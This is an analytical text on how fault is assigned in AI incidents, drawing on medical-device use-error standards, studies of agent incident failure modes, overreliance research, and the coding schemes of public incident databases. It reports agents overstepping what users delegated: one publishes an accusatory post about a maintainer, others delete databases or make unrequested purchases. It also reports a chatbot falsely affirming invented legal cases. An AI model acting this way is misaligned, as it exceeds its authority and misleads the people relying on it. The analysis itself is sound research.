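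*Medical devices* (2020), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard known as IEC 62366-1, divides "normal use" into correct use and use error. A nurse who misreads a pump's display is therefore still using the pump normally, and the manufacturer has to assess and reduce that risk. If the manufacturer has followed the standard's process, its device is presumed to be acceptably usable unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. Such evidence can come from incidents after the device goes on sale, which is a good reason not to record them as the user's fault.

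An annex to the standard explains that its drafters chose the wording because they thought poor interface design caused use errors much more often than carelessness did. Good figures on this are hard to find. In a review of 1,573 device recalls from 2006 to 2008, published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the reviewer judged that human factors were at issue in 810. However, that total includes some software malfunctions, and recalls concern products that somebody already considers defective, so the figure is little help in estimating how often a product's design is to blame for a user's mistake.

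Twenty years after the word changed, Bethune complained that people still blamed users for bad design. *Don't Blame the User*, a chapter on usability testing, observes that every use error involves a user who can be blamed, and that observers with a stake in the device find it easier to blame that person. The FDA wants a fuller account because, as its reporting page *Human Factors* warns, other users may make the same error with worse consequences.

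The vocabulary needs some care when applied to AI. The IEC's *Medical devices* (2014), the previous edition of the standard, did not apply to clinical decisions about the use of a device. It covered a doctor who misread a number on a screen, but probably not one who read the number correctly and was wrong to believe it. Many AI incidents involve the second kind of mistake. The FDA's definition also depends on the manufacturer having expected a particular use, but the developer of a general-purpose agent may have expected almost any use.

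### Foreseeable misuse and abnormal use

Medical-device practice still leaves room to blame users. The IEC's standard has a category of "abnormal use", which manufacturers do not have to control through the standard's process. To fall in this category, the user must have deliberately violated normal use, and the manufacturer must have no further reasonable way to control the conduct through the design of the interface. The examples are recklessness, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, adds a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms so that they will not distract anyone.

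An investigator can call something abnormal use only if the user did it on purpose and the manufacturer could not reasonably have done more. The second condition is easy to overlook, but it makes the label partly a finding about the manufacturer.

A separate risk management standard, ISO 14971, uses the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Johner Institute quotes the standard as defining this as use the manufacturer did not intend but which "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The misuse may be deliberate or accidental. Manufacturers have to plan for patients sharing a single-use lancet with their family, because this is foreseeable even though the instructions forbid it. They can leave out misuse that isn't reasonably foreseeable, such as a surgeon trying out a general-purpose disposable scalpel in experimental brain microsurgery.

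The institute suggests that anything that has happened once should count as foreseeable. That rule makes sense for a manufacturer preparing for the next incident, but an investigator should not apply it to the first one, because that would be hindsight bias. She can instead ask what the manufacturer would have found if it had looked. The FDA's list of hazard sources includes uses that a manufacturer "could have anticipated but did not consider". The agency also accepts that the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate, and tells manufacturers to go by how severe the harm could be.

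Suppose a user of a coding tool turns off its approval prompts and the agent then deletes a database. This is foreseeable use rather than abnormal use, even though she acted deliberately, because the developer built the switch, knew that people would use it, and could have kept the prompt just for deletions. If the instructions warned against turning the prompts off, it may be foreseeable misuse. Jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, is closer to abnormal use. Developers can foresee jailbreaking too and have to defend against it, but that duty does not excuse the user.

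### How configuration shapes what a user can do

The study by Wang and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to sort agent incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. The researchers began with 3,754 records: 2,249 from the AIAAIC Repository and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database, as of June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". This gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then read the linked news reports and excluded 255 records that involved no agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between the agent and a person, which left 695 incidents.

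To estimate how many incidents they had missed, they screened 280 of the records their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate they missed around 230 altogether, so the 695 are probably about three quarters of the eligible incidents in the two databases. All 23 fit the existing categories.

The researchers built their categories from the incidents, starting with 200 and revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They also sorted the incidents into two autonomy bands. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent led and the user delegated, approved or watched. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve systems that only produced text, because the researchers' definition of an agent includes chatbots and smart speakers.

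| Stage | Failure mode | What went wrong for people | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | They did not know it was an AI, or in what capacity it acted | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | They could not tell where information came from or who had checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | They could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do | 19 | 19 |
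| | Insufficient control | They could not easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | It went beyond what they understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | They could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
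| | Intervention or handoff failure | They tried to stop it or hand over to a person, and this failed | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | They could not undo, correct or get redress for the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | Its behaviour moved away from its role or their wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Access granted for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 |
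| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | They came to rely on it for support, judgement or work they used to do | 49 | 5 |

An incident can have several modes, and the average is about 1.6. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.95 for the autonomy band and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the modes, with behavioural drift the lowest. That is good agreement, but the two coders had written the definitions together, so people who had only the codebook might agree less often.

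All 12 modes occurred in both bands. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on the configuration as well as the model. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the deployment had only allowed the agent to report its findings, the same misreading would have produced a list instead of a purchase. On this view, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the deployment.

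The argument is persuasive, but the incidents illustrate it more than they prove it. Showing that configuration makes the difference would require comparing cases where only the configuration changed and the model and task stayed the same, and news reports rarely offer such pairs. The databases do not record the autonomy level. The replication of the Replit deletion provides a little evidence, because the commercial coding tools prevented the harm by asking for permission, but it includes only six runs of those tools.

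The incidents also run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so comparing the two bands partly means comparing old products with new ones. The high band groups users who approved a detailed plan with users who saw only a summary afterwards, although the first group had far more chance to prevent the harm. Like any counts from these databases, the figures cannot show how often a mode occurs in practice.

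A safeguard can exist and still not protect anyone. An approval step can be missing for the one operation that matters, the agent can skip it, or it can become a formality. An investigator who reads that "the user had to approve all changes" should check for each of these failures before concluding that the user had control.

### Four modes that matter most for fault

**Boundary violation** is the most common mode, appearing in about 38% of incidents in each band. The definition depends on what the user understood they had delegated, so the investigator has to find out what that was and whether the product gave them reason to think it. In one case, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code from an agent because an AI had written it. The agent, whose task was to contribute code, looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Few users would have thought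 to forbid this in advance, but someone chose to let the agent publish without approval, and an investigator can examine that choice.

**No timely intervention** occurs in 1% of incidents at low autonomy and 22% at high autonomy. In the PocketOS incident, the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to react. A person cannot be at fault for failing to stop something they had no time to stop, so the question of fault moves to an earlier decision. At a financial firm, someone induced an agent to export 45,000 customer records by making the request look like routine administration. The export required no approval, so the question is whether the person who decided that was at fault.

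**Overextension of delegated authority** concerns permissions that remain in effect after their purpose has ended. The owners of more than 20,000 GitHub repositories made them private or deleted them, yet Microsoft Copilot could still return cached copies. The owners had done what they could to withdraw access. Wang and colleagues also place the Kiro outage in this category, because the agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions. In such cases, the last person to use the permission may never have decided to grant it, so the investigator should look for whoever could have let it expire.

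The dependency incidents mostly involve people who became attached to chatbots, and 49 of the 54 are at low autonomy. The form of dependency that matters most for blaming an operator is a supervisor who stops supervising, but the study has little evidence on it. The main example is the Williston crash. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. He had used the system for months and posted videos praising it.

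### Overreliance and the irony of automation

Overreliance means accepting or delegating more than a system's reliability in the situation justifies. Calling a failure overreliance does not establish who caused it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of how it arises in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for long periods, and they lose the skills they would need to take over because they no longer practise them. A more reliable system therefore leaves its supervisor less prepared to handle a failure.

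Experiments with people checking AI output fit this account. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong in a plausible way. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

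Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but if Bainbridge is right, this could make people worse at catching the rest. An employer who tells staff to "check everything the AI produces" should not count on them to check much after a few hundred correct answers in a row.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes a British immigration case in which human review went wrong. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to detect people taking English tests for others, and two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings. The reviewers still classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas on that basis. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much and used its output as the starting point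 for their own judgement.

Nearly every recording got the same flag, which was obvious from the totals but hard for a reviewer to notice while looking at a single recording. The overreliance came partly from the reviewers and partly from the organisation, which didn't have anyone check whether the totals were plausible. An investigator who interviewed only the reviewers would miss the organisation's part.

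People can also defer to a system they do not trust. NarxCare gives American doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not replace them. But many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score, and patients in pain go without medicine. It is accurate to say that the doctor could have overridden the score, but that leaves out the risk to her licence.

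The usual remedies for overreliance are unreliable. Hoffmann reports that explanations of an AI system's output have made overreliance worse in some studies. People who know little about AI tend to rely on it too much, while those who know more can distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate. A recommendation to "train users better" therefore needs evidence that training would have changed what this user did.

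### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

When supervision fails, the supervisor is the easiest person to blame. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. As summarised by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the moral and legal blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system. This may happen accidentally or intentionally. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives an earlier example from before Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, when the motor industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers rather than its own designs.

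The "liability sink" that Ryan and colleagues describe is much the same position seen from the operator's side. Applying Elish's concept is a stronger claim, and an investigator first has to show both that the person had limited control and that people misattributed responsibility to them.

The 2018 crash in Tempe is the best-known AI case, and fault in it is harder to assign than it first appears. The NTSB found that Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then repeatedly reclassified her, and Ryan and colleagues explain that it lost the record of her path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. When it recognised that a collision was imminent, a one-second delay designed to prevent needless braking held back its response. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

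The safety driver had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk analysis and driver monitoring, a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a system that seems to work), the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight of test cars.

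Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, then charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The idea of a crumple zone fits the late warning, since nobody could have acted on an alarm that came a fifth of a second before impact, and the safety driver had no control over the software's errors. It fits her inattention less well, because she could see the road, she had a brake pedal, and her only job was to watch. Uber made the lapse more likely by putting one person alone in a car that nearly always drove itself, and by hardly checking whether she watched. That is a reason to think Uber shared the fault, but not that she had none. The criminal case distorted the division of fault by charging only her.

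Fault is harder to assign to the staff at Uber. Ryan and colleagues distinguish accountability, which means facing the reactions of others, from attributability, which requires that someone brought the outcome about voluntarily. They hold Uber as an institution morally responsible for its safety culture. They find only a causal link between the staff and the poor risk analysis, because the staff worked under heavy pressure to deliver and felt unable to raise concerns. The same reasoning could soften the judgement on the driver, who was alone on a monotonous night shift, and an investigator who applies it to engineers should be ready to apply it to her.

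Other operators had even less chance to prevent the failure. Hoffmann notes that US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which driver-assistance software returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. A log of such a crash may correctly record that the human was driving at impact, but this is very misleading because the human had almost no time to react.

### When the fault is the user's

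Some users misuse a system deliberately. In 2023, members of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice software to make celebrities appear to voice hateful messages. They understood what they were doing and got the result they wanted, so this does not meet the definition of a use error, and there is no need to check whether a confusing screen misled them. The developer can still ask how to make such abuse harder.

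Warnings can be evidence about both the user and the design. The Tesla driver at Williston received seven visual and six audible warnings in 37 minutes. They are strong evidence that he could have known he was supposed to hold the wheel, but they are also evidence about the car, because Autopilot remained available even though he kept taking his hands off the wheel. A warning counts most heavily against a user when it identifies the particular danger, comes early enough to act on, and does not look like dozens of others that turned out to be harmless.

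The clearest cases against users come from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. He told the court he had not realised that it could make cases up. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He gave particular weight to the two lawyers' decision to stand by the cases after the other side and the court had failed to find them.

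The questions about the user's position show why this outcome is fair, while blaming PocketOS's staff for the nine-second deletion would not be. The lawyers could see the citations, and checking a legal database would have shown them within minutes that the cases did not exist. Nothing reached the court until a lawyer signed it, and they then had weeks to withdraw the brief. They also had a duty to check sources that predated chatbots. They had some excuse only for what they could not have known, and it no longer held once their opponents wrote that the cases could not be found. The same excuse is much weaker now, after years of publicity.

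Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an outside academic found after publication. The client was paying for expert work it could rely on, so checking was the firm's duty, even if no one there knew the references were false.

Lawyers have continued to file invented citations in hundreds of cases, and when so many trained people make the same mistake, their tools and working conditions should be examined too. The High Court in London took this view in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). It held that lawyers who use AI must check its research against authoritative sources, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps because guidance alone had not been enough. A developer could help by linking each citation to a real judgment or marking it as unverified.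 The lawyer who signs the filing would still be responsible for checking it, because a design can invite a mistake that the user had every opportunity to catch.

Before blaming a user for bypassing a safeguard, an investigator should find out why she did it. If she turned off approval prompts to save a few seconds, knowing it was against the rules, she chose to take the risk. But if every engineer on her team turned them off because the daily targets left no time to read them, the investigator should interview whoever set the targets.

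## Coding the incident in the existing databases

Deloitte's report for the Australian government contained invented references. It is a good test of the public incident databases because a model and a firm both clearly contributed to the failure. Wang and colleagues include the case among their 695 agent incidents and report that the false material came from a chain of tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

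An investigator can explain such a joint failure in two sentences, but a database needs a coding scheme with fixed values that someone can count later. A coder would file the Deloitte report under AI failure, human failure or both, depending mainly on which of the current schemes they used.

### The schemes in the AI Incident Database

The AIID hosts several classification schemes contributed by outside organisations and has no single scheme of its own. Sidhu and colleagues trace this policy to the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

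Two of the schemes come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's annotators applied the earlier one, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, to 100 incidents. Its field for intent has three values: "accident" (72 incidents), "deliberate or expected" (4) and "unclear" (24). The choice among them depends on whether the system behaved as someone responsible for it expected, not on whether anyone wanted the harm. If a scheduling program does what its buyer ordered and leaves staff with unworkable hours, the right value is "deliberate or expected", even though nobody meant to hurt them.

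The field for autonomy has the values "high" (no human takes part in carrying out the action), "medium" (the system decides and a human oversees the result) and "low" (the system makes a suggestion, and a human decides and acts). A third field, "causative factors within AI system", has three substantive values, and coders can choose more than one:

- "Specification" means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really intended.
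- "Robustness" means that the system operated unsafely because of its environment or the inputs it received.
- "Assurance" means that nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it ran.

All three describe the system, and the scheme has no field for what people did wrong. "Party responsible for AI system" means whoever had operational control, not whoever was at fault. For the Deloitte report, a coder would enter a technical cause and name Deloitte as "responsible", but neither entry would record that the firm failed to check the references.

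CSET's second scheme, CSETv1, focuses on the link between system and harm. An event counts as AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm that "can be directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. Many incidents in the database do not meet this definition. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* shows that only 6 of the 15 annotated incidents in education meet it, as do 59 of the 82 in information and communication.

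The word "directly" is hard to apply to joint failures. A person at Deloitte decided to hand over the report, so a strict coder could say that the harm followed from that decision. A more lenient coder could say that the false references were the harm and that the model wrote them. The lenient reading is probably closer to CSET's practice, since Hoffmann describes a "chain of harm" that can run through several events and includes cases in which human reviewers approved a system's wrong output.

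The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) covers technical causes in more detail. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for outsiders, who rarely know exactly what went wrong. The annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation, then the technology, then technical failures such as "distributional bias". The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential", links it to a passage in the source and explains the choice. Annotators can also add new labels.

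In the first 41 incidents, annotators found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident and marked slightly more than half of all labels "potential". The share was probably higher for causes alone, because the labels also include the system's goal, which is nearly always known. The "potential" modifier is the best idea in any of these schemes because it lets a coder record a suspicion without presenting it as a finding.

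GMF has a drawback for statistics, however. When the sources do not describe the technology or the failure, annotators take guidance from the labels of earlier incidents with the same goal. An early guess can therefore reappear in later entries, so a count of "potential" causes will partly measure what previous annotators thought likely.

The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository has just three fields:

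- **Entity:** human, AI or other.
- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional or other.
- **Timing:** pre-deployment, post-deployment or other.

The taxonomy was designed to sort risks described in the literature, and Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between such risk categories and records of past incidents as an open problem. For example, a user usually suffers harm after deployment, but the decisive mistake may have been a flaw in the training data or a permission that someone set months earlier. A coder who enters "post-deployment" for timing may be describing the harm, the cause or both.

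In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* listed CSETv1, GMF and the MIT taxonomy as applied. CSETv0 was no longer on the list, although its 100 coded incidents remain on the site. A taxonomy's presence on the list does not show that anyone is still using it to code incidents. CSET applied its framework to a little over 200 of the database's roughly 1,500 incidents, and Sidhu and colleagues found that no scheme covered the whole database. The MIT taxonomy has come closest to full coverage because its tracker uses a language model to code incidents.

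### The OECD's list of links

The OECD's 2025 reporting framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One of the seven is the question "How is the AI system(s) related to the incident". Perset and colleagues define a set of answers in an annex and allow submitters to add others.

| Link | When it applies | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The system is the primary reason, through a malfunction or wrong output | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
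| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary role | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | The system missed something it was expected to handle | A fraud detector passes suspicious transactions |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A user depends on the system too much, or someone misuses it on purpose | A physician accepts a wrong treatment; someone uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent |
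| Human error: developer | People made mistakes in building the system | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Human error: operator | The operator lacked skill, configured the system wrongly, monitored it badly or applied it to the wrong task | An operator misinterprets a recommendation |
| Human error: user | The user misunderstood an output, gave a wrong input or lacked training | A driver unaware of a collision stops the car from changing lanes to avoid it |
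| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks the law | A system violates data protection rules |

This is the most useful list of its kind for a joint failure because submitters can select every link that applies. According to the annex, the links are "not mutually exclusive". For the Deloitte report, a coder can record the model's false output, the overreliance and the firm's inadequate monitoring together.

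The definitions require coders to rank causes, which the multiple-choice format seemed to avoid. "Direct cause" means the primary reason and "contributing factor" means a secondary role, so a coder cannot sensibly choose both for one system. When two causes were both necessary, such as inventing the references and failing to check them, nothing in the evidence makes one of them primary.

The category "overreliance and intentional misuse" covers both a tired physician who relies too heavily on an AI system and someone who uses one to spy on people. Perset and colleagues distinguish the two in their definitions, but a table that counts only the six main categories will combine them.

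The "user error" entry has the problem that medical-device regulators tried to solve by changing the term to "use error". In the OECD's example, the driver did not know about the collision. An investigator would want to know whether the car had alerted her and how much time she had. If the display was blank, a coder would have to put the car's share of the fault under "other" or "developer error", and would need a reason to look for it.

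### CSET's mechanisms, the Agent Incident Registry and AIAAIC

Hoffmann's six mechanisms of harm are CSET's newest way of sorting incidents. She derived them from the 200 or so incidents that CSET had annotated, then checked them against a random sample of another 200. Three are intentional:

- **Harm by design:** the developer built the system for a harmful purpose.
- **AI misuse:** a user turns a system to harmful ends against its developer's intentions.
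- **Attacks on AI systems:** an attacker makes the system behave harmfully.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failures:** the system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output.
- **Failures of human oversight:** the people and the machine fail as a team.
- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended, but in a setting where it causes harm.

The "integration harm" category lets coders record incidents that fit neither "AI error" nor "human error" well. During the pandemic, for example, an audit found that Amazon's search engine ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. Nothing had malfunctioned and nobody was attacking the system.

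Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once. She lists as an AI failure an Arkansas program that calculated how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Its errors affected more than 19% of beneficiaries. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. This was also a failure of oversight, and a count of "AI failures" would leave out the agency's part. Hoffmann also treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is fair to the companies, but it will make intentional harm look rarer wherever they keep their decisions private.

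The Agent Incident Registry is the only one of these collections devoted to agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must have one of four causal roles:

| Causal role | Records | Share with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 33% |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 42% |
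| A human acted on the output | 36 | 86% |
| Someone only elicited a response | 2 | Not reported |

The roles are mutually exclusive, but coders can add an "agency_debatable" flag, which 113 records have. Every record must also include a supporting quotation from a source, and coders mark a field as missing if the source does not settle it. These are good practices, but the authors' employer sells security products for agents, and an independent process for correcting records was not yet running in September.

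The AIAAIC Repository is larger, and its curators continue to add incidents. According to Kumar and colleagues' comparison, they code risk, harm, sector, system and governance, but have no explicit field for how an agent caused the event. A reader has to look for the cause in the entry's text or title. The title of the Deloitte entry refers to an "AI error-strewn government report" and doesn't mention the people who were supposed to check the report.

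### One failure, coded in every scheme

The values below follow from the published definitions and the known facts about the Deloitte report. The databases' own editors may have chosen differently.

| Scheme and field | Value for the Deloitte report | What the value leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0, intent | "Accident", if nobody at Deloitte expected false references | Whether they should have expected them |
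| CSETv0, autonomy | "Low" | Nothing important |
| CSETv0, causative factors | "Specification" | The missing check |
| CSETv1, link to harm | Directly linked, on a lenient reading | Deloitte's decision to hand the report over |
| GMF, technical failure | A "potential" cause, such as generating text without a source | Every human contribution |
| MIT, entity | "AI" or "human" | Whichever the coder did not choose |
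| MIT, intent and timing | "Unintentional", "post-deployment" | Whether anyone was careless |
| OECD, link | "Direct cause" or "contributing factor", with overreliance and operator error | Little, if the coder selects all that apply |
| CSET's six mechanisms | "AI failure" and "failure of human oversight" | Which of Deloitte's checks failed |
| AIAAIC | Fields for risk and harm | The cause, except in the text |
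| Agent Incident Registry, causal role | "Human acted on output", if the tool chain counts as an agent | The model's invention of the references |

No option in the MIT entity field describes this incident accurately, because the evidence shows that both a person and an AI system caused it. "AI" suggests that Deloitte played no part, and "human" suggests that the model worked correctly. A reader would take "other" to mean that neither a person nor an AI system was the cause.

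A careful tie-break rule does not solve this problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD, AIAAIC and AIID databases, and gave each one a single primary failure mode. Where several failures contributed, coders chose the one closest to the harm. In one incident, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a "general robustness and reliability failure", which counts as a failure of the model. Yet they describe the model's error as ordinary and attribute the severity to the procedure around it, which had no step for a person to confirm the alert before armed officers responded. That missing step was arguably closer to the harm than the false alarm, so the rule does not clearly produce the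 code they chose.

Some of their categories also combine two parties' contributions. "Overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design" covers 146 incidents, including the death of a fourteen-year-old who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. The label doesn't separate the user's overreliance from the developer's misleading design, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the design made the user's mistake more likely, which is often the main question about fault.

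The schemes also contradict each other, in ways that matter to anyone who combines their data:

- **Who caused it.** A coder who reasons that the model wrote the false references will choose "AI" in the MIT taxonomy. The Agent Incident Registry's definitions lead to "human acted on output" for the same event. Both codes can follow from a correct reading of the facts.
- **Whether it was intentional.** Hoffmann treats overreliance as a failure of human oversight, which is unintentional. The OECD's main category combines it with intentional misuse.
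- **How autonomous the system was.** The OECD records a system's "maximum autonomy level". CSETv1 records how autonomously it operated at the time of the incident, and Kumar and colleagues code the authority the agent exercised in the event. If a company uses a fully autonomous agent only to draft letters for a clerk to approve, the OECD's value is the highest on the scale, while the other two are low.
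- **Which way the numbers run.** In CSETv1, level 1 means fully autonomous and level 3 means that a human decides. Someone who merges these codes with a scale on which higher numbers mean more autonomy will reverse every finding about it.

A coder who has to use a single-choice field should state in the free-text description that the failure was joint and name the rule that decided the code, for example "coded AI because the first error was the model's". Anyone who later disagrees with the rule can then find the affected records and recode them.

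### How far coders agree

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement between coders, because two people who choose at random will sometimes pick the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

Suppose two coders label 100 incidents as caused by "human" or "AI". They both choose "human" for 55 incidents and both choose "AI" for 25, so they agree on 80%. Over the whole set, one coder used "human" 60 times and the other 70 times. If they had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of incidents. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

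(0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two coders and missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.20 and the expected disagreement is about 0.46, which gives an alpha of 0.56.

Both measures fall sharply when nearly every incident has the same label. Suppose two coders each mark 95 of 100 incidents "post-deployment", and they agree on 92. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Despite their 92% agreement, the coders have hardly shown that they can recognise the rare "pre-deployment" cases. A database that reports only percentage agreement for a field like timing therefore gives readers little evidence that the coding is reliable.

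Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on a random sample of 150 of their incidents, before the coders discussed their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking a plausible worst case. By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. The alpha for failure mode is at the bottom of that range, and the researchers treat all findings that depend on the failure modes as provisional.

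Coders probably agree less about cause than about harm because a news report usually describes the injury or loss, while the coder often has to infer what led to it. This study is only modest evidence for the difference, since a gap of 0.06 in a sample of 150 could partly be chance. It shows more clearly that the coders had trouble separating violations of contextual norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. The choice between improper and malicious use is worth checking against the source, because a user who strays outside a product's purpose deserves a very different judgement from one who wants to hurt someone.

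Wang and colleagues' coders agreed more closely on their 12 failure modes, probably in part because they could assign several modes to one incident. Suppose two coders both believe that weak governance and misuse contributed equally to an incident. They will agree completely if they can record both, but if each must choose one and does so at random, they will disagree half the time. Part of the measured disagreement about cause may therefore come from a form that allows only one answer.

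Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to report agreement statistics for the Agent Incident Registry, because the second person who checked all 487 records could see the first person's labels. They instead test how much the disputed records could matter. Among the records where the agent acted, 33% involved real harm. That share would fall to 27% if every disputed record were coded to lower it as much as possible, and rise to 42% if they were all coded to raise it. Other databases could do the same with little extra work, and such a range is easier to interpret than a kappa.

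### The language-model coder

The MIT tracker uses a language model to code incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the process as it stood in April 2025. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet received the raw reports on an incident, summarised them and assigned the causal codes. In a separate call, the model rated the severity of each harm using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications.

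By this description, the causal codes did not have the same protection. The model assigned them in the first call from the full reports, including any headlines about a rogue AI or a careless user. Those headlines may have biased the codes, and someone should test for this, for example by recoding a sample of incidents from summaries without the commentary.

Informal checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. Mylius gives no such figure for cause. The tool produces a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating, which is more than most human coders record, so a reader who doubts a code can see how the model arrived at it.

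MIT makes a stronger claim for the current tracker. It states that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article will follow. MIT still advises users to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to validate them.

How reassuring "comparable to two experts" is depends on how well the experts agree with each other. If two experts reach a kappa of 0.6 on cause, a tool that matches them will often be wrong or at least disputable. The comparison also probably makes the tool look slightly better than it is, because an expert would usually agree more often with a consensus, which smooths out individual mistakes, than with one colleague. A fairer test would compare how well the tool and a single expert each agree with the consensus, separately for each field.

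A language model also makes its mistakes consistently. If it tends to label the fault "human" whenever a report mentions a user's typing error, it will do so throughout the 1,500 records, whereas the errors of two people with opposite habits would partly cancel out. Consistent errors can seriously distort percentages calculated from the records, though they matter little to someone who looks up one incident and reads the justification.

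### What "x% of incidents caused by humans" can support

Suppose a database contains 1,000 incidents. In 400 of them only a person failed, in 300 only the AI system failed, and in 300 both did. If coders must choose one cause and go by the last mistake before the harm, they may put most of the joint failures under "human", and the share of incidents attributed to humans could be as much as 70%. If they go by the first mistake instead, it could be as little as 40%. Letting coders select both causes avoids these arbitrary rules, and the database will then show that people failed in 70% of incidents and AI systems in 60%.

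The labels of broad groups can mislead in a similar way. Jiao and colleagues place 779 of their 1,331 incidents (59%) under "Human, Organizational, and Contextual Deployment Failures" and 196 (15%) under model behaviour and technical failure. The larger group includes companies that broke rules on children's data and developers who designed chatbots to seem like friends, so its size does not show that humans caused most AI harm to children. It is mostly evidence that the harm did not come from the model alone, and even that depends on codes with an alpha of 0.67.

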